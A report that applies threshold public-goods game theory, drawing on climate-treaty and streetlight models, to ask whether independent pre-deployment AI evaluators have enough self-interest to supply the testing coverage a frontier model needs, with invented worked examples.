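# Can independent AI evaluators be given incentives to test enough? The pivotal-shortfall condition in threshold games

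## Independent testing before release, and games with a threshold

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but they also let outside organisations, called evaluators, look for dangerous capabilities. These are things a model can do that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. Several evaluators often test the same model, and each covers only part of what needs testing.

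Suppose five evaluators share the testing of one new model. They need to put in a total of 100 tester-weeks to catch a certain dangerous capability if the model has it. A tester-week is one person's useful testing for one week. Each evaluator has agreed to supply 20, and four do, but the fifth has other work and supplies only 12. The total is 92, so nobody runs the test that would have exposed the capability, and the company releases the model without knowing it is there.

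The fifth evaluator saved itself eight weeks of work, and most of the harm will fall on people who had no part in the arrangement. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, identifies when self-interest alone would give that evaluator reason to do its full share, given that the other four do theirs. The pivotal-shortfall condition requires that falling short would save each member of the group no more than that member would itself lose by causing the failure.

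The model comes from economists' work on public goods and climate treaties. No known study has applied it to AI evaluators. This report does so by analogy, and the figures in its five-evaluator example are invented.

### What outside evaluators do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to find out what a model could do for someone determined to get the most out of it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes four methods. Automated tests give the model large sets of questions and tasks, and a second model grades the answers. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, often a "flag" hidden somewhere in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute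 allowed a few days for a light automated round, one to two weeks for a standard round with some manual work, and several weeks for the deepest. It also thought the science was too young for a good result to certify a model as safe.

That guidance dates from before February 2025, and the models have changed since. OpenAI has pointed out that many early evaluations treated a model as a chatbot that answers a question, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. Tests now have to cover this kind of work, and good ones are scarce. When the American non-profit METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several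 weeks, but the tasks were too easy to put an upper bound on what it could do. METR wrote that a more confident answer would have required more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

The three main kinds of evaluator are government bodies like the AI Security Institute, non-profits like METR, and commercial firms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen among the firms that evaluate AI systems for clients. The consultancy Accenture joined them in September 2026, when it and Anthropic each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its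 *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Evaluators in any one group may therefore have different sources of funding, and they will not all fear the same losses.

How much a tester-week achieves depends on access, which the developer controls. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the evaluator train the model further. Evaluators often get only black-box access, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Security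 Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access makes a false negative, in which a dangerous capability goes undetected, more likely.

Two developers went further in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic started giving a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over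 time.

Evaluators only advise developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with third-party assessments in support. In the United States, even this advice depends largely on voluntary pledges. Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An evaluator's finding therefore protects the public only if the developer acts on it, and this dependence will lower one of the numbers below.

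### Nash equilibrium and three kinds of game

This example has two evaluators instead of five. Each has promised 20 tester-weeks at $10,000 a week, so a full share costs $200,000. For simplicity, each does either its whole share or nothing. They will catch the capability only if both do their shares. Otherwise, the model is released untested in some crucial respect, and each evaluator expects to lose contracts, donations or reputation worth $500,000. The table gives the results in hundreds of thousands of dollars, with evaluator A's first.

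| | B does its share | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A does its share** | −2, −2 | −7, −5 |
| **A does nothing** | −5, −7 | −5, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. The top left cell, where both evaluators do their shares and each gets −2, is an equilibrium. If A alone stopped working, it would avoid the 2 for its share but lose 5, leaving it with −5, and the same is true of B. The bottom right cell, where neither works and each gets −5, is also an equilibrium. If either evaluator started working alone, it would get −7, because one share of the testing catches nothing and the loss of 5 would still occur.

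A game like this, with several equilibria and one that everybody prefers, is a coordination game. Both evaluators prefer −2 to −5, and neither is tempted to cheat once it is confident that the other will do its part. Coordination can fail without that confidence, because if A suspects that B will do nothing, A's best reply is to do nothing too.

One change turns this game into a prisoners' dilemma, which is harsher. Working still costs 2 and the loss is still 5, but each completed share now reduces both evaluators' losses by 1.5, whatever the other evaluator does. Since working costs an evaluator 2 and reduces its own loss by only 1.5, it does better by holding back whether the other works (−3.5 against −4) or not (−5 against −5.5). Both hold back and end at −5, although both would have ended at −4 if they had worked. Trust doesn't help, because an evaluator that fully trusted its partner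 to work would still hold back.

The two games differ in how work turns into safety. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who contributed nothing to it. A threshold public good is produced only when total contributions reach a set level. Extra work has no benefit if the total stays below that level or has already reached it. A participant is pivotal if their contribution decides whether the total reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 100 tester-weeks and five evaluators each supply exactly 20, all five are pivotal, because the group fails if any one of them supplies a week less. In this way, a threshold can remove the temptation to free-ride.

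It does so only if the loss is large enough. If the loss in the table falls from 5 to 1, the good equilibrium disappears, because an evaluator that does nothing now loses 1, less than the 2 it would lose by working. Both evaluators are better off idle than if both worked, but the public, which the table leaves out, is worse off.

The analogy with climate treaties is weakest here. A country that helps push the climate past a dangerous tipping point has to live in the changed climate, so it automatically suffers a loss. An evaluator that misses a capability may suffer little more than anyone else from the resulting harm, and any extra loss has to come from being blamed.

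### Notation, and where an evaluator's loss comes from

Let there be n evaluators. Evaluator i supplies coverage x_i, the amount of useful testing it does, and each unit of coverage costs it c. Write X for the total, x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n. The coverage threshold T is the total at which the group would catch the dangerous capability if the model had it. Should X fall below T, evaluator i expects a private loss of ℓ_i on top of its costs. Its total bill is then:

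- c·x_i if X ≥ T
- c·x_i + ℓ_i if X < T

In the running example n is 5, T is 100 tester-weeks and c is $10,000, so an equal share T/n is 20 tester-weeks and costs $200,000. These quantities are modest by current standards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people inside OpenAI for four months, which alone amounts to roughly 100 tester-weeks. The variable x_i counts useful testing rather than hours. An evaluator with poor access needs more hours to do the same amount of useful testing, so a developer that restricts access in effect raises c.

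The private loss ℓ_i is the least familiar of these quantities and probably the hardest to measure. It helps to split it into three factors:

ℓ_i = p × q_i × D_i

Here p is the extra chance of harm that a shortfall creates, beyond the risk that would remain with full coverage. A shortfall leads to harm only if the model has the capability, nobody else catches it in time, and the developer would have acted on a warning. The second factor, q_i, is the chance that, once harm has happened, somebody traces it to evaluator i's missing work. D_i is what evaluator i then loses in funding, clients, future access and reputation, plus any damages a court awards.

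Suppose an evaluator would lose $10 million if it took the blame. With p at 10% and q_i at 50%, its private loss is $500,000, the figure used in the table. If q_i falls to 10% and nothing else changes, the loss falls to $100,000. That is half the cost of the evaluator's share, so self-interest no longer supports doing the work, even though the danger to the public is the same.

There is reason to think q_i is often low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that GPT-5's outside testers were under non-disclosure agreements during the pre-deployment period and needed OpenAI's approval to publish that work,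 though METR did publish its full report. If outsiders cannot see who agreed to test what, they will struggle to say afterwards whose part was missing. Gaps are easier to find when an evaluator openly states the limits of its testing, as METR did for Mythos 5. But the evaluator can also cite such a statement as a fair defence, so the net effect could be to raise or lower ℓ_i.

The formula does not account for conscience. Many people at non-profit evaluators presumably took the job because they worry about the harm itself, and they may do their full share even when ℓ_i is close to zero. That is a reason for some optimism about particular organisations. But conscience is a weak basis for a testing system, especially one that is now drawing in large commercial firms, and the pivotal-shortfall condition describes what would hold without it.

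The model also makes three assumptions about testing that are open to doubt. First, it assumes that contributions add up, so that a week from one evaluator can replace a week from another. The AI Security Institute found that an AI model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, which suggests that extra weeks in one area may do little for a gap in another. Second, it assumes that evaluators can divide coverage at will and supply 12 weeks as easily as 20, but some tests can't be divided this way. To check whether an AI model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws, one testing team would have to buy details of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and buying half the details of a flaw would be useless. Third, it assumes that everyone knows T. METR, with its 38 tasks and no upper bound,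 could not have said how many more tasks it would have needed.

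## The equilibrium condition when the required coverage is known

Economists worked out in the 1980s how a threshold can make people contribute out of self-interest. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), each member of a group either makes a fixed contribution to a threshold public good or makes none. McBride's *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (2004) sets out how each member's payoff depends on what the others do. In the table, v is the value of the good to that member and c is the cost of contributing.

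| | Too few others contribute (lost cause) | Others are exactly one short (pivotal) | Enough others contribute (redundant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | −c | v − c | v − c |
| **Don't contribute** | 0 | 0 | v |

A player gains by contributing only in the middle column, and only if the good's value to them, v, exceeds their contribution, c. When exactly the required number contribute, each contributor is pivotal and would lose v by withholding c, while anyone else who joined in would waste c, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that this holds whether or not contributors get their money back when the group fails.

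Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people contribute any amount. Their example is a streetlight, which the group gets if contributions cover its cost. They showed that contributions form an equilibrium if they add up exactly to the cost and nobody gives more than the light is worth to them. If a light costs $100 and three neighbours value it at $60, $50 and $20, contributions of $50, $40 and $10 are an equilibrium, and so are $60, $40 and $0. Contributions of $70, $30 and $0 are not, because the first neighbour would rather go without the light than pay $70. If the three valuations added up to less than $100, no split of the cost would be an equilibrium.

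### From streetlights to tester-weeks

To carry this over to testing, replace the value of a streetlight with the private loss ℓ_i that evaluator i avoids when the group reaches the coverage threshold T. Suppose the other evaluators together supply T − x_i, which leaves a gap of exactly x_i weeks. Evaluator i can choose among four courses:

- It can supply more than x_i. The group had enough at x_i, so the extra weeks cost money and prevent nothing.
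- It can supply exactly x_i, for a bill of c·x_i.
- It can supply some weeks but fewer than x_i. It then pays for those weeks and suffers the loss ℓ_i as well.
- It can supply nothing and suffer only ℓ_i.

Supplying exactly x_i is cheaper than supplying more, and supplying nothing is cheaper than supplying too little. That leaves a choice between a bill of c·x_i and a loss of ℓ_i, so the evaluator does its share only if

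c·x_i ≤ ℓ_i

This is the simplest form of the pivotal-shortfall condition. Dividing both sides by c gives a ceiling of ℓ_i/c, the largest number of weeks that evaluator i will supply even when full coverage depends on its contribution. With a cost of $10,000 a week and a private loss of $500,000, the ceiling is 50 weeks. An equal share for each of five evaluators is 20 weeks, well below the ceiling, so full coverage is an equilibrium.

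The same reasoning rules out every total between zero and T. In the earlier example, five evaluators supplied 92 weeks when they needed 100. Any one of the four who had done their share could have added the missing eight weeks for $80,000 and avoided a loss of $500,000. If they had known that the total would fall short whatever they did, they would have done nothing. A total of 92 can only come from a mistake or a surprise, such as the fifth evaluator stopping communication until it is too late for the others to react.

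The condition also doesn't determine how the evaluators split the work. The other four could have accepted the fifth evaluator's 12 weeks and covered the rest between them. With ceilings of 50 weeks, two evaluators could even do all the work while the other three did none. Every evaluator would like to be one of those three, so they have reason to bargain over the split even when nobody wants the testing to fail.

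The derivation simplifies by treating ℓ_i as the same however large the shortfall, so the cheapest way to fall short is to do nothing. In practice, an evaluator that supplied 12 weeks out of 20 has a record of work to point to, and outsiders may find it harder to trace the failure to the missing eight. If the chance of tracing it were only 5%, the private loss would be $50,000, less than the $80,000 saving. The evaluator would then do less than its full share, even though it would never abandon the work altogether. Strictly, the saving from each possible shortfall must be no greater than the loss that shortfall would bring.

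### Why "nobody tests" is usually an equilibrium too

If the other evaluators do nothing, evaluator i would have to supply all of T to make any difference. It won't if the cost, c·T, is more than its potential loss, ℓ_i, or if it lacks the staff. If at least one of these conditions holds for each evaluator, nobody gains by testing alone, so "nobody tests" is an equilibrium. In the example, 100 weeks would cost a lone evaluator $1 million, twice what it stands to lose.

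The recycling game in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (Chessa, Chessa and colleagues, 2026) shows how limited capacity alone can have this effect. Two players each have 56 items to sort. Recycling an item correctly earns €0.10 and putting it in general waste earns €0.20, so each recycled item costs a player €0.10. If the pair recycles at least 84 items, each player gets a €10 bonus. The bonus would more than cover the €8.40 cost of recycling all 84 alone, but each player has only 56 items. In equilibrium, either both players recycle nothing and earn €14.20 each, or the pair recycles exactly 84 items. If they recycle 42 each, each earns €20.

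Both equilibria exist, but these arguments don't determine which one a group will reach. There is some reason to worry about the bad one. In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) proved that when people gradually take up whatever strategy is doing better, a state where nobody contributes is stable if contributing leaves a person worse off when none of their partners contribute. This is true of threshold games that require more than one contributor, because a lone contributor gives something up and gets nothing in return.

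The good equilibrium is easier to upset. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) analyses a game in which six players start with €40 each and contribute over ten rounds. If they contribute less than €120 in total, each loses 90% of their remaining money. A player who gives nothing keeps €4 if the group fails, so nobody will give more than €36 to prevent failure. Any set of contributions that totals €120, with no player giving more than €36, is an equilibrium, and so is everyone giving nothing. But if one player gives too little in an early round, the others' best reply may be to stop contributing, and it certainly is once the target is out of reach.

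Adding players can make success less likely. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, considered groups that are larger than the number of contributors they need and haven't agreed on who will contribute. Each member contributes with the same probability. Even in the best equilibrium of this kind, a larger group is less likely to succeed. If the group needs six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth, groups of more than 22 can't sustain any contributions this way. A long list of qualified evaluators may therefore be less useful than a short list that assigns evaluators to tasks.

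Bagnoli and Lipman reached a more hopeful result for contributions of money. In their game, a collector returns all contributions if they fall short, so people pay only if the group gets its streetlight. Suppose a light costs $1 and is worth 60 cents to each of two people. It is an equilibrium for both to offer nothing. But neither has reason to offer more than 60 cents, so each knows that an offer below 40 cents will fail, while an offer between 40 and 60 cents might succeed and risks nothing. If both reason this way, they get the light.

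Nobody can return a week of testing, so this argument doesn't carry over directly. Evaluators could get nearly the same effect by pledging weeks in advance and starting work only once the pledges reached 100. An evaluator would then risk little by pledging its share, if the others kept their pledges.

### Barrett's treaties and the trouble with side benefits

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) extended the idea from streetlights to international agreements. Earlier theorists assumed that climate damage rises smoothly with emissions, and concluded that treaties would achieve little because no one can force countries to comply. Barrett added a known threshold beyond which every country suffers a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough, a country that does less than its share brings the catastrophe on itself, so the treaty only has to specify each country's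 share and, in his words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

Barrett illustrated this with a game almost identical to the six-player one. Suppose players can give any amount in a single round and a treaty asks each for €20. If one player withdraws, the other five can cut their total contribution to €84, or €16.80 each, knowing that the outsider will pay up to €36 to save the rest of its money. The five end up with €23.20 each, but the outsider has €4 instead of €20, so nobody withdraws.

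Five evaluators with ceilings of 50 weeks could in theory make the same threat. If one left, the other four would supply 50 weeks in total and leave the other 50 to the one that left. But they would have to be ready to leave a dangerous model half tested if that evaluator refused, and the public would bear most of the consequences. Barrett's countries can make the threat because he assumes that a treaty binds those who sign it. Evaluators working under separate contracts with a developer have no comparable agreement.

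His full model adds two features to the simple one. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and effort brings some benefit even if the group misses the threshold. His letters differ from those for testing, and in particular his X is a loss, similar to ℓ_i, while the X used for testing is total coverage. In his model:

- N is the number of countries, and Q is the total cut in emissions that avoids the catastrophe.
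- A country that cuts its emissions by q pays cq²/2, so c determines how steeply costs rise.
- Every unit that any country cuts gives each country a side benefit b, because it slows gradual warming.
- X is the damage to each country if the total falls short of Q.

Suppose all the other countries cut Q/N. The remaining country can do the same, or it can give up on the threshold and cut only b/c, the amount that is worth its cost for the side benefit alone. Comparing the two payoffs shows that full contribution is an equilibrium if

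X ≥ (cQ/N − b)²/2c

For the countries as a group, the alternative is different. If they all gave up on the threshold together, they would still each cut bN/c, since a unit cut by one country benefits all N. Avoiding the catastrophe is collectively worthwhile if

X ≥ (cQ/N − bN)²/2c

Barrett's example has 20 countries, a threshold of 600, and b and c both equal to 1, so an equal share is 30. A country that does its share pays 450 and receives a side benefit of 600, leaving it with 150. If it cuts only 1 while the others do their share, it pays 0.5, receives 571 and suffers X, leaving it with 570.5 − X. It therefore prefers to do its share if X is at least 420.5. If all 20 countries give up together and cut 20 each, each pays 200, receives 400 and suffers X, leaving it with 200 − X. As a group they should avoid the catastrophe if X is at least 50.

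For any damage between 50 and 420.5, all 20 countries would be better off avoiding the catastrophe, but each would gain by holding back, so they are in a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett found that, for these figures, a treaty can't solve this problem anywhere in that range.

This middle range exists only because of the side benefits. With b at zero, both conditions become X ≥ 450, and avoiding the catastrophe is an equilibrium whenever it is worthwhile. Barrett found this surprising, and argued that a country which deviates suffers less when the others' cuts also slow gradual warming, so side benefits increase the incentive to deviate. His formula doesn't quite support that explanation. The country enjoys the benefit of the others' cuts whether it deviates or not, and the damage needed to deter it from deviating falls slightly as b rises from 0 to 1, from 450 to 420.5. The middle range appears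 because the damage that makes the effort worthwhile for the group falls much further, from 450 to 50, since the group counts the side benefit to all 20 countries and each country counts only its own.

Testing has side benefits too. A test that doesn't settle whether a model has the dangerous capability may still expose a smaller flaw or produce tools that other evaluators can use. These benefits make full coverage more valuable to everyone, but the evaluator that runs the test gets only some of the gain.

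A related difficulty arises when more than one level of coverage is useful. Bagnoli and Lipman gave an example with two streetlights. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Each of two people values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7, so the second is worth 1.4 to the pair and adds only 1.3 to the cost. They should buy both. But if they do, one of them must be paying at least 1.15. That person could pay 1 less and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them, because the remaining 1.3 still buys the first. The efficient outcome is therefore not an equilibrium. Similarly, if 60 weeks of testing would catch a crude form of a capability and 100 weeks a subtle form, an evaluator that held back might lose only the benefit of catching the subtle form, so it would have less reason to do its full share than if any shortfall made all the testing useless.

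### Five evaluators who fall short

Now suppose that the five evaluators are less well placed than before. The threshold is still 100 tester-weeks, but poor access has doubled the cost of a useful week to $20,000, so an equal share of 20 weeks costs $400,000. A shortfall adds 5 percentage points to the chance of harm, where it previously added 10. The chance of being blamed is still 50%, and blame would still cost an evaluator $10 million. Its private loss is

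ℓ = 0.05 × 0.5 × $10,000,000 = $250,000

An evaluator that holds back saves $400,000 and expects to lose $250,000, so the condition fails by $150,000 even if the evaluator is certain that the other four will do their part.

No division of the work makes full coverage an equilibrium. At $20,000 a week, each evaluator will do at most 12.5 weeks of testing to avoid a $250,000 loss. Five evaluators will therefore do at most 62.5 of the 100 weeks required, so any division of the full amount gives at least one of them more than it will do. The only equilibrium is that nobody tests.

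Adding three evaluators would solve the problem only if each newcomer feared blame as much as the original five do. The eight ceilings of 12.5 weeks would then add up to exactly 100. But with more evaluators, outsiders may find it harder to tell whose work was missing. If the chance of tracing a failure to any one evaluator fell in inverse proportion to the number of evaluators, their private losses would still total $1.25 million however many joined.

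Timing could make some difference. Dannenberg and colleagues point out that a player who has already contributed may find it worth giving more than an equal share at the end so that the earlier contributions are not wasted. An evaluator that had already completed eight of its 20 weeks would have $240,000 left to spend, just below its private loss, and would finish its weeks if the others were going to finish theirs. But an evaluator that considered the full cost beforehand would not begin.

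### A general test

Real evaluators differ in their costs, in what they stand to lose and in how much work they can take on. Let k_i be evaluator i's capacity, the most weeks it could supply, and c_i its own cost per week. It will supply no more than the lesser of k_i and ℓ_i/c_i. Full coverage can be an equilibrium if and only if these limits add up to at least T:

Σ min(k_i, ℓ_i/c_i) ≥ T

If the limits add up to less than T, any split that reaches T requires at least one evaluator to do more than it can or more than is worth its while. If they add up to T or more, each evaluator can be given a share within its limit so that the shares total exactly T, and then no evaluator gains by changing its own share. This second result assumes that weeks of testing can be divided freely and added together, which is often not true of real tests.

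The table applies the test to five invented evaluators with a threshold of 100.

| Evaluator | Capacity (weeks) | Private loss | Cost per week | Loss ÷ cost (weeks) | Limit (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $900,000 | $20,000 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 80 | $600,000 | $20,000 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 10 | $500,000 | $20,000 | 25 | 10 |
| D | 40 | $150,000 | $10,000 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 40 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 5 | 5 |

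The limits add up to 105, so full coverage can be an equilibrium, although equal shares of 20 would exceed the limits for C, D and E. C is short of staff and wouldn't supply another hour even if its private loss doubled. The other limits depend on the private loss or the cost of testing. D stands to lose little but has good access and a low cost per week, so it will do three times as much as E.

The limits also determine which evaluators must contribute. Without A, the other four would supply at most 60 weeks, so A has to supply at least 40. The same calculation gives minimums of 25 weeks for B, 5 for C, 10 for D and 0 for E. *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (Angulo, 2026) derives similar limits for local groups that run a network of emergency radio relays and share its cost. Any group can switch off its relay and keep using whatever still works, so it will pay no more than the value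 of the service that its withdrawal would destroy. Together, the groups can cover the cost only if these maximum payments add up to at least that much.

Angulo also found that fragile networks can support larger bills. When one of eight relays in a ring drops out, only one unit of service is lost, because the other seven stay connected. The ring can therefore support a bill of 8. If the same eight relays stand in a line, losing one near the middle cuts the line in two. Depending on which relay drops out, the loss is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 or 1, so the line can support a bill of 20. Similarly, a backup evaluator that would probably catch what the others missed makes the public safer if they fail, but it also reduces what each of them expects to lose by failing, and so lowers their ceilings.

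### Most of the damage falls outside the group

Evaluators, unlike Barrett's countries, escape most of the damage, so their private losses can be a tiny fraction of the public's. Suppose that misuse of the undetected capability would do $1 billion of damage. A shortfall makes that misuse 5 percentage points more likely, so it costs the public $50 million on average. Full coverage costs $2 million, so its expected benefit is 25 times its cost, and it would be worth buying for any damage above $40 million. But the evaluators would make the same decision whether the damage was $40 million or $40 billion, unless greater damage also brought them more blame.

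In Barrett's model, individual and collective interests coincide if there are no side benefits or if there is only one country. Neither condition would be enough here. A single evaluator with a private loss of $250,000 would still turn down a job that costs $2 million, even with no one to free-ride on. Cooperation among evaluators can't fix this, because even if all five acted as one organisation, the $2 million cost would exceed their combined private loss of at most $1.25 million.

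Angulo found a milder version of the same gap. A relay operator deciding whether to leave considers only its own loss of service, although everyone else would lose service too. Even in the most favourable network, the largest bill members will cover approaches only a quarter of the total benefit as the group grows. By comparison, the five evaluators would pay at most $1.25 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm, or 2.5%.

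Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems which developers fixed before release. Both are government bodies, and a government might count harm to its citizens as its own loss. If a public institute acted as though it would bear even a tenth of the $1 billion, its expected loss from a shortfall would be $5 million. If it had enough staff, it would do all 100 weeks of testing alone, so "nobody tests" would no longer be an equilibrium. The private evaluators could then leave the work to it. How far a real institute behaves like this depends on whether harm to the public also hurts its budget and its managers' careers, which is hard to know from outside.

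Very little research directly addresses what evaluators stand to gain or lose. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that Bova and colleagues identified declining incentives for vigilance in AI auditing markets. The same paper models one AI system that solves tasks and another that audits it. In this model, a larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often, and how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If human evaluators respond similarly, harsher penalties for developers might not produce more testing unless the evaluators' payoffs also changed.

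Barrett mentions that governments created the missing incentive themselves to protect the ozone layer. This would ordinarily have been a prisoners' dilemma, but the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-destroying chemicals, used trade restrictions to turn it into a coordination game. With climate thresholds, he wrote, the chance to coordinate is "a gift from Mother Nature". AI evaluators have no such natural incentive, so the missing $150,000 per evaluator would have to come from payments, penalties or legal duties.

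## When tests cannot be split into equal, interchangeable shares

When evaluators can't divide tests freely, or one evaluator's weeks of testing can't replace another's, the incentive to do a full share may strengthen, weaken or disappear.

### Test suites that an evaluator builds whole or not at all

To test whether a model can break into a company's network, an evaluator has to build a network for it to attack, set it goals and work out how to score the results. Doing only half of this work may be useless. If testing comes in blocks, each evaluator has to round its limit down to a whole number of blocks. For the five invented evaluators in the earlier table, blocks of 5 weeks leave the limits unchanged, but larger blocks lower them.

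| Size of block | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 45 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 105 |
| 10 weeks | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 20 weeks | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Nobody's costs or losses have changed, but with blocks of 10 weeks the evaluators can no longer reach 100.

In the extreme case, each evaluator has a single suite of tests, which it either builds or doesn't. Chen, Tao and Yu studied such choices in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021). In one of their examples, a town asks residents to donate collectibles and opens a museum if it receives enough. Each resident gives a whole collection or keeps it. If the museum opens, everyone benefits in proportion to the total value of the donations, though some residents care about museums more than others.

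Chen and colleagues first considered the case where a museum that only just reached its target would be worth at least as much to each resident as that resident's own collection. Every minimal group of donors is then an equilibrium. A group is minimal if it reaches the target but would miss it if any one member left.

A minimal group need not be the smallest one possible. Suppose five evaluators have suites that take 50, 50, 40, 35 and 25 weeks at $10,000 a week, and each would lose $500,000 from a shortfall. The two largest suites add up to 100 weeks, and so do the three smallest. The suites of 50, 40 and 35 weeks also make a minimal group, because removing any one would bring their 125-week total below the required 100. All three groups are equilibria, even though the last does 25 weeks more testing than necessary.

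Cooperation can fail when somebody has to give more than they get back. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a project needs 10. Three people can give 2 each and a fourth can give 9, so the project can't reach 10 without the fourth. But the fourth person's benefit is half the total contributed, which is at most 7.5, so they prefer to keep their 9, and the project fails even though the group has 15.

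In another example, large and small contributors can't work together. The project needs 12, ten people have 2 each, five people have 5 each, and each person's benefit is 35% of the total contributed. Six small contributors can succeed with 12, and three large ones can succeed with 15. A mixed group can't, because a large contributor recovers their 5 only if the total is at least 14.3, and any small contributor could then leave without bringing the total below 12.

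Chen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a successful equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution. This hardly matters for five evaluators, who can form only 31 groups. The difficulty also comes from benefits that grow with the total, whereas an evaluator's private loss from a shortfall is fixed in the testing model. That allows a simple check, which excludes every evaluator whose suite would cost more than its private loss. If the remaining suites add up to at least T, some minimal group of them is an equilibrium. Otherwise, full coverage can't be an equilibrium.

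### Specialists and the weakest link

Weeks of testing are interchangeable only if every evaluator can do every test. A team that can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work may be unable to test the model's ability to break into computers.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses city walls to illustrate a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer made in 1983. If a wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work, safety depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

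Testing can resemble any of these. Effort adds up when evaluators divide a long list of similar tasks. Testing is a best-shot problem when all evaluators are looking for the same thing and only one needs to find it, such as a way to make a model give dangerous help. It is a weakest-link problem when each evaluator covers a domain that nobody else can cover.

In Varian's model, each person weighs the cost of effort against a higher chance that the system works. With total effort or best shot, only the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio does any work, and everyone else free-rides. With a weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the person who does least, so people match each other's effort. The person with the lowest benefit-cost ratio limits how much effort the group can sustain. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of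 Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be least with a weakest link and greatest with best shot, and found this in their experiments.

Suppose a model needs 40 weeks of testing for biology, 35 for cyberattacks and 25 for loss of control, and each domain has one specialist evaluator. Testing costs $10,000 a week. The biology and cyber specialists would each lose $500,000 from a shortfall, and the loss-of-control specialist would lose $200,000. Their limits are therefore 50, 50 and 20 weeks. These add up to 120, so if weeks were interchangeable, full coverage could be an equilibrium. But the loss-of-control specialist won't do 25 weeks, and the 25 weeks that the other two could spare are no use in its domain. The condition has to hold separately in each domain d, where T_d is the coverage that the domain needs and ℓ_d is its specialist's private loss:

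c·T_d ≤ ℓ_d

How the other two specialists respond depends on who gets the blame. If each fears blame only for its own domain, they keep testing, and there are three separate decisions. But if a disaster in any domain would discredit everyone who tested the model, this is a true weakest-link game. The other two can no longer protect themselves by testing, so they stop as well.

A specialist is always pivotal in its own domain, which strengthens its incentive because it can't hope that somebody else will fill the gap. But nobody can make up for its failure either, and when blame is shared, this risk weakens the others' incentive. Suppose the biology specialist thinks that each of the other two has a 90% chance of finishing. Its own work will matter 81% of the time and save it $405,000 on average, just over the $400,000 the work costs. If it puts their chances at 85%, the saving falls to $361,000,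 and it does better not to start. With four other specialists at 90%, the saving would be $328,000.

Varian found that when people's costs differ, adding people tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with very high costs. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include somebody with very low costs. If everyone in a weakest-link system is identical, their best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size.

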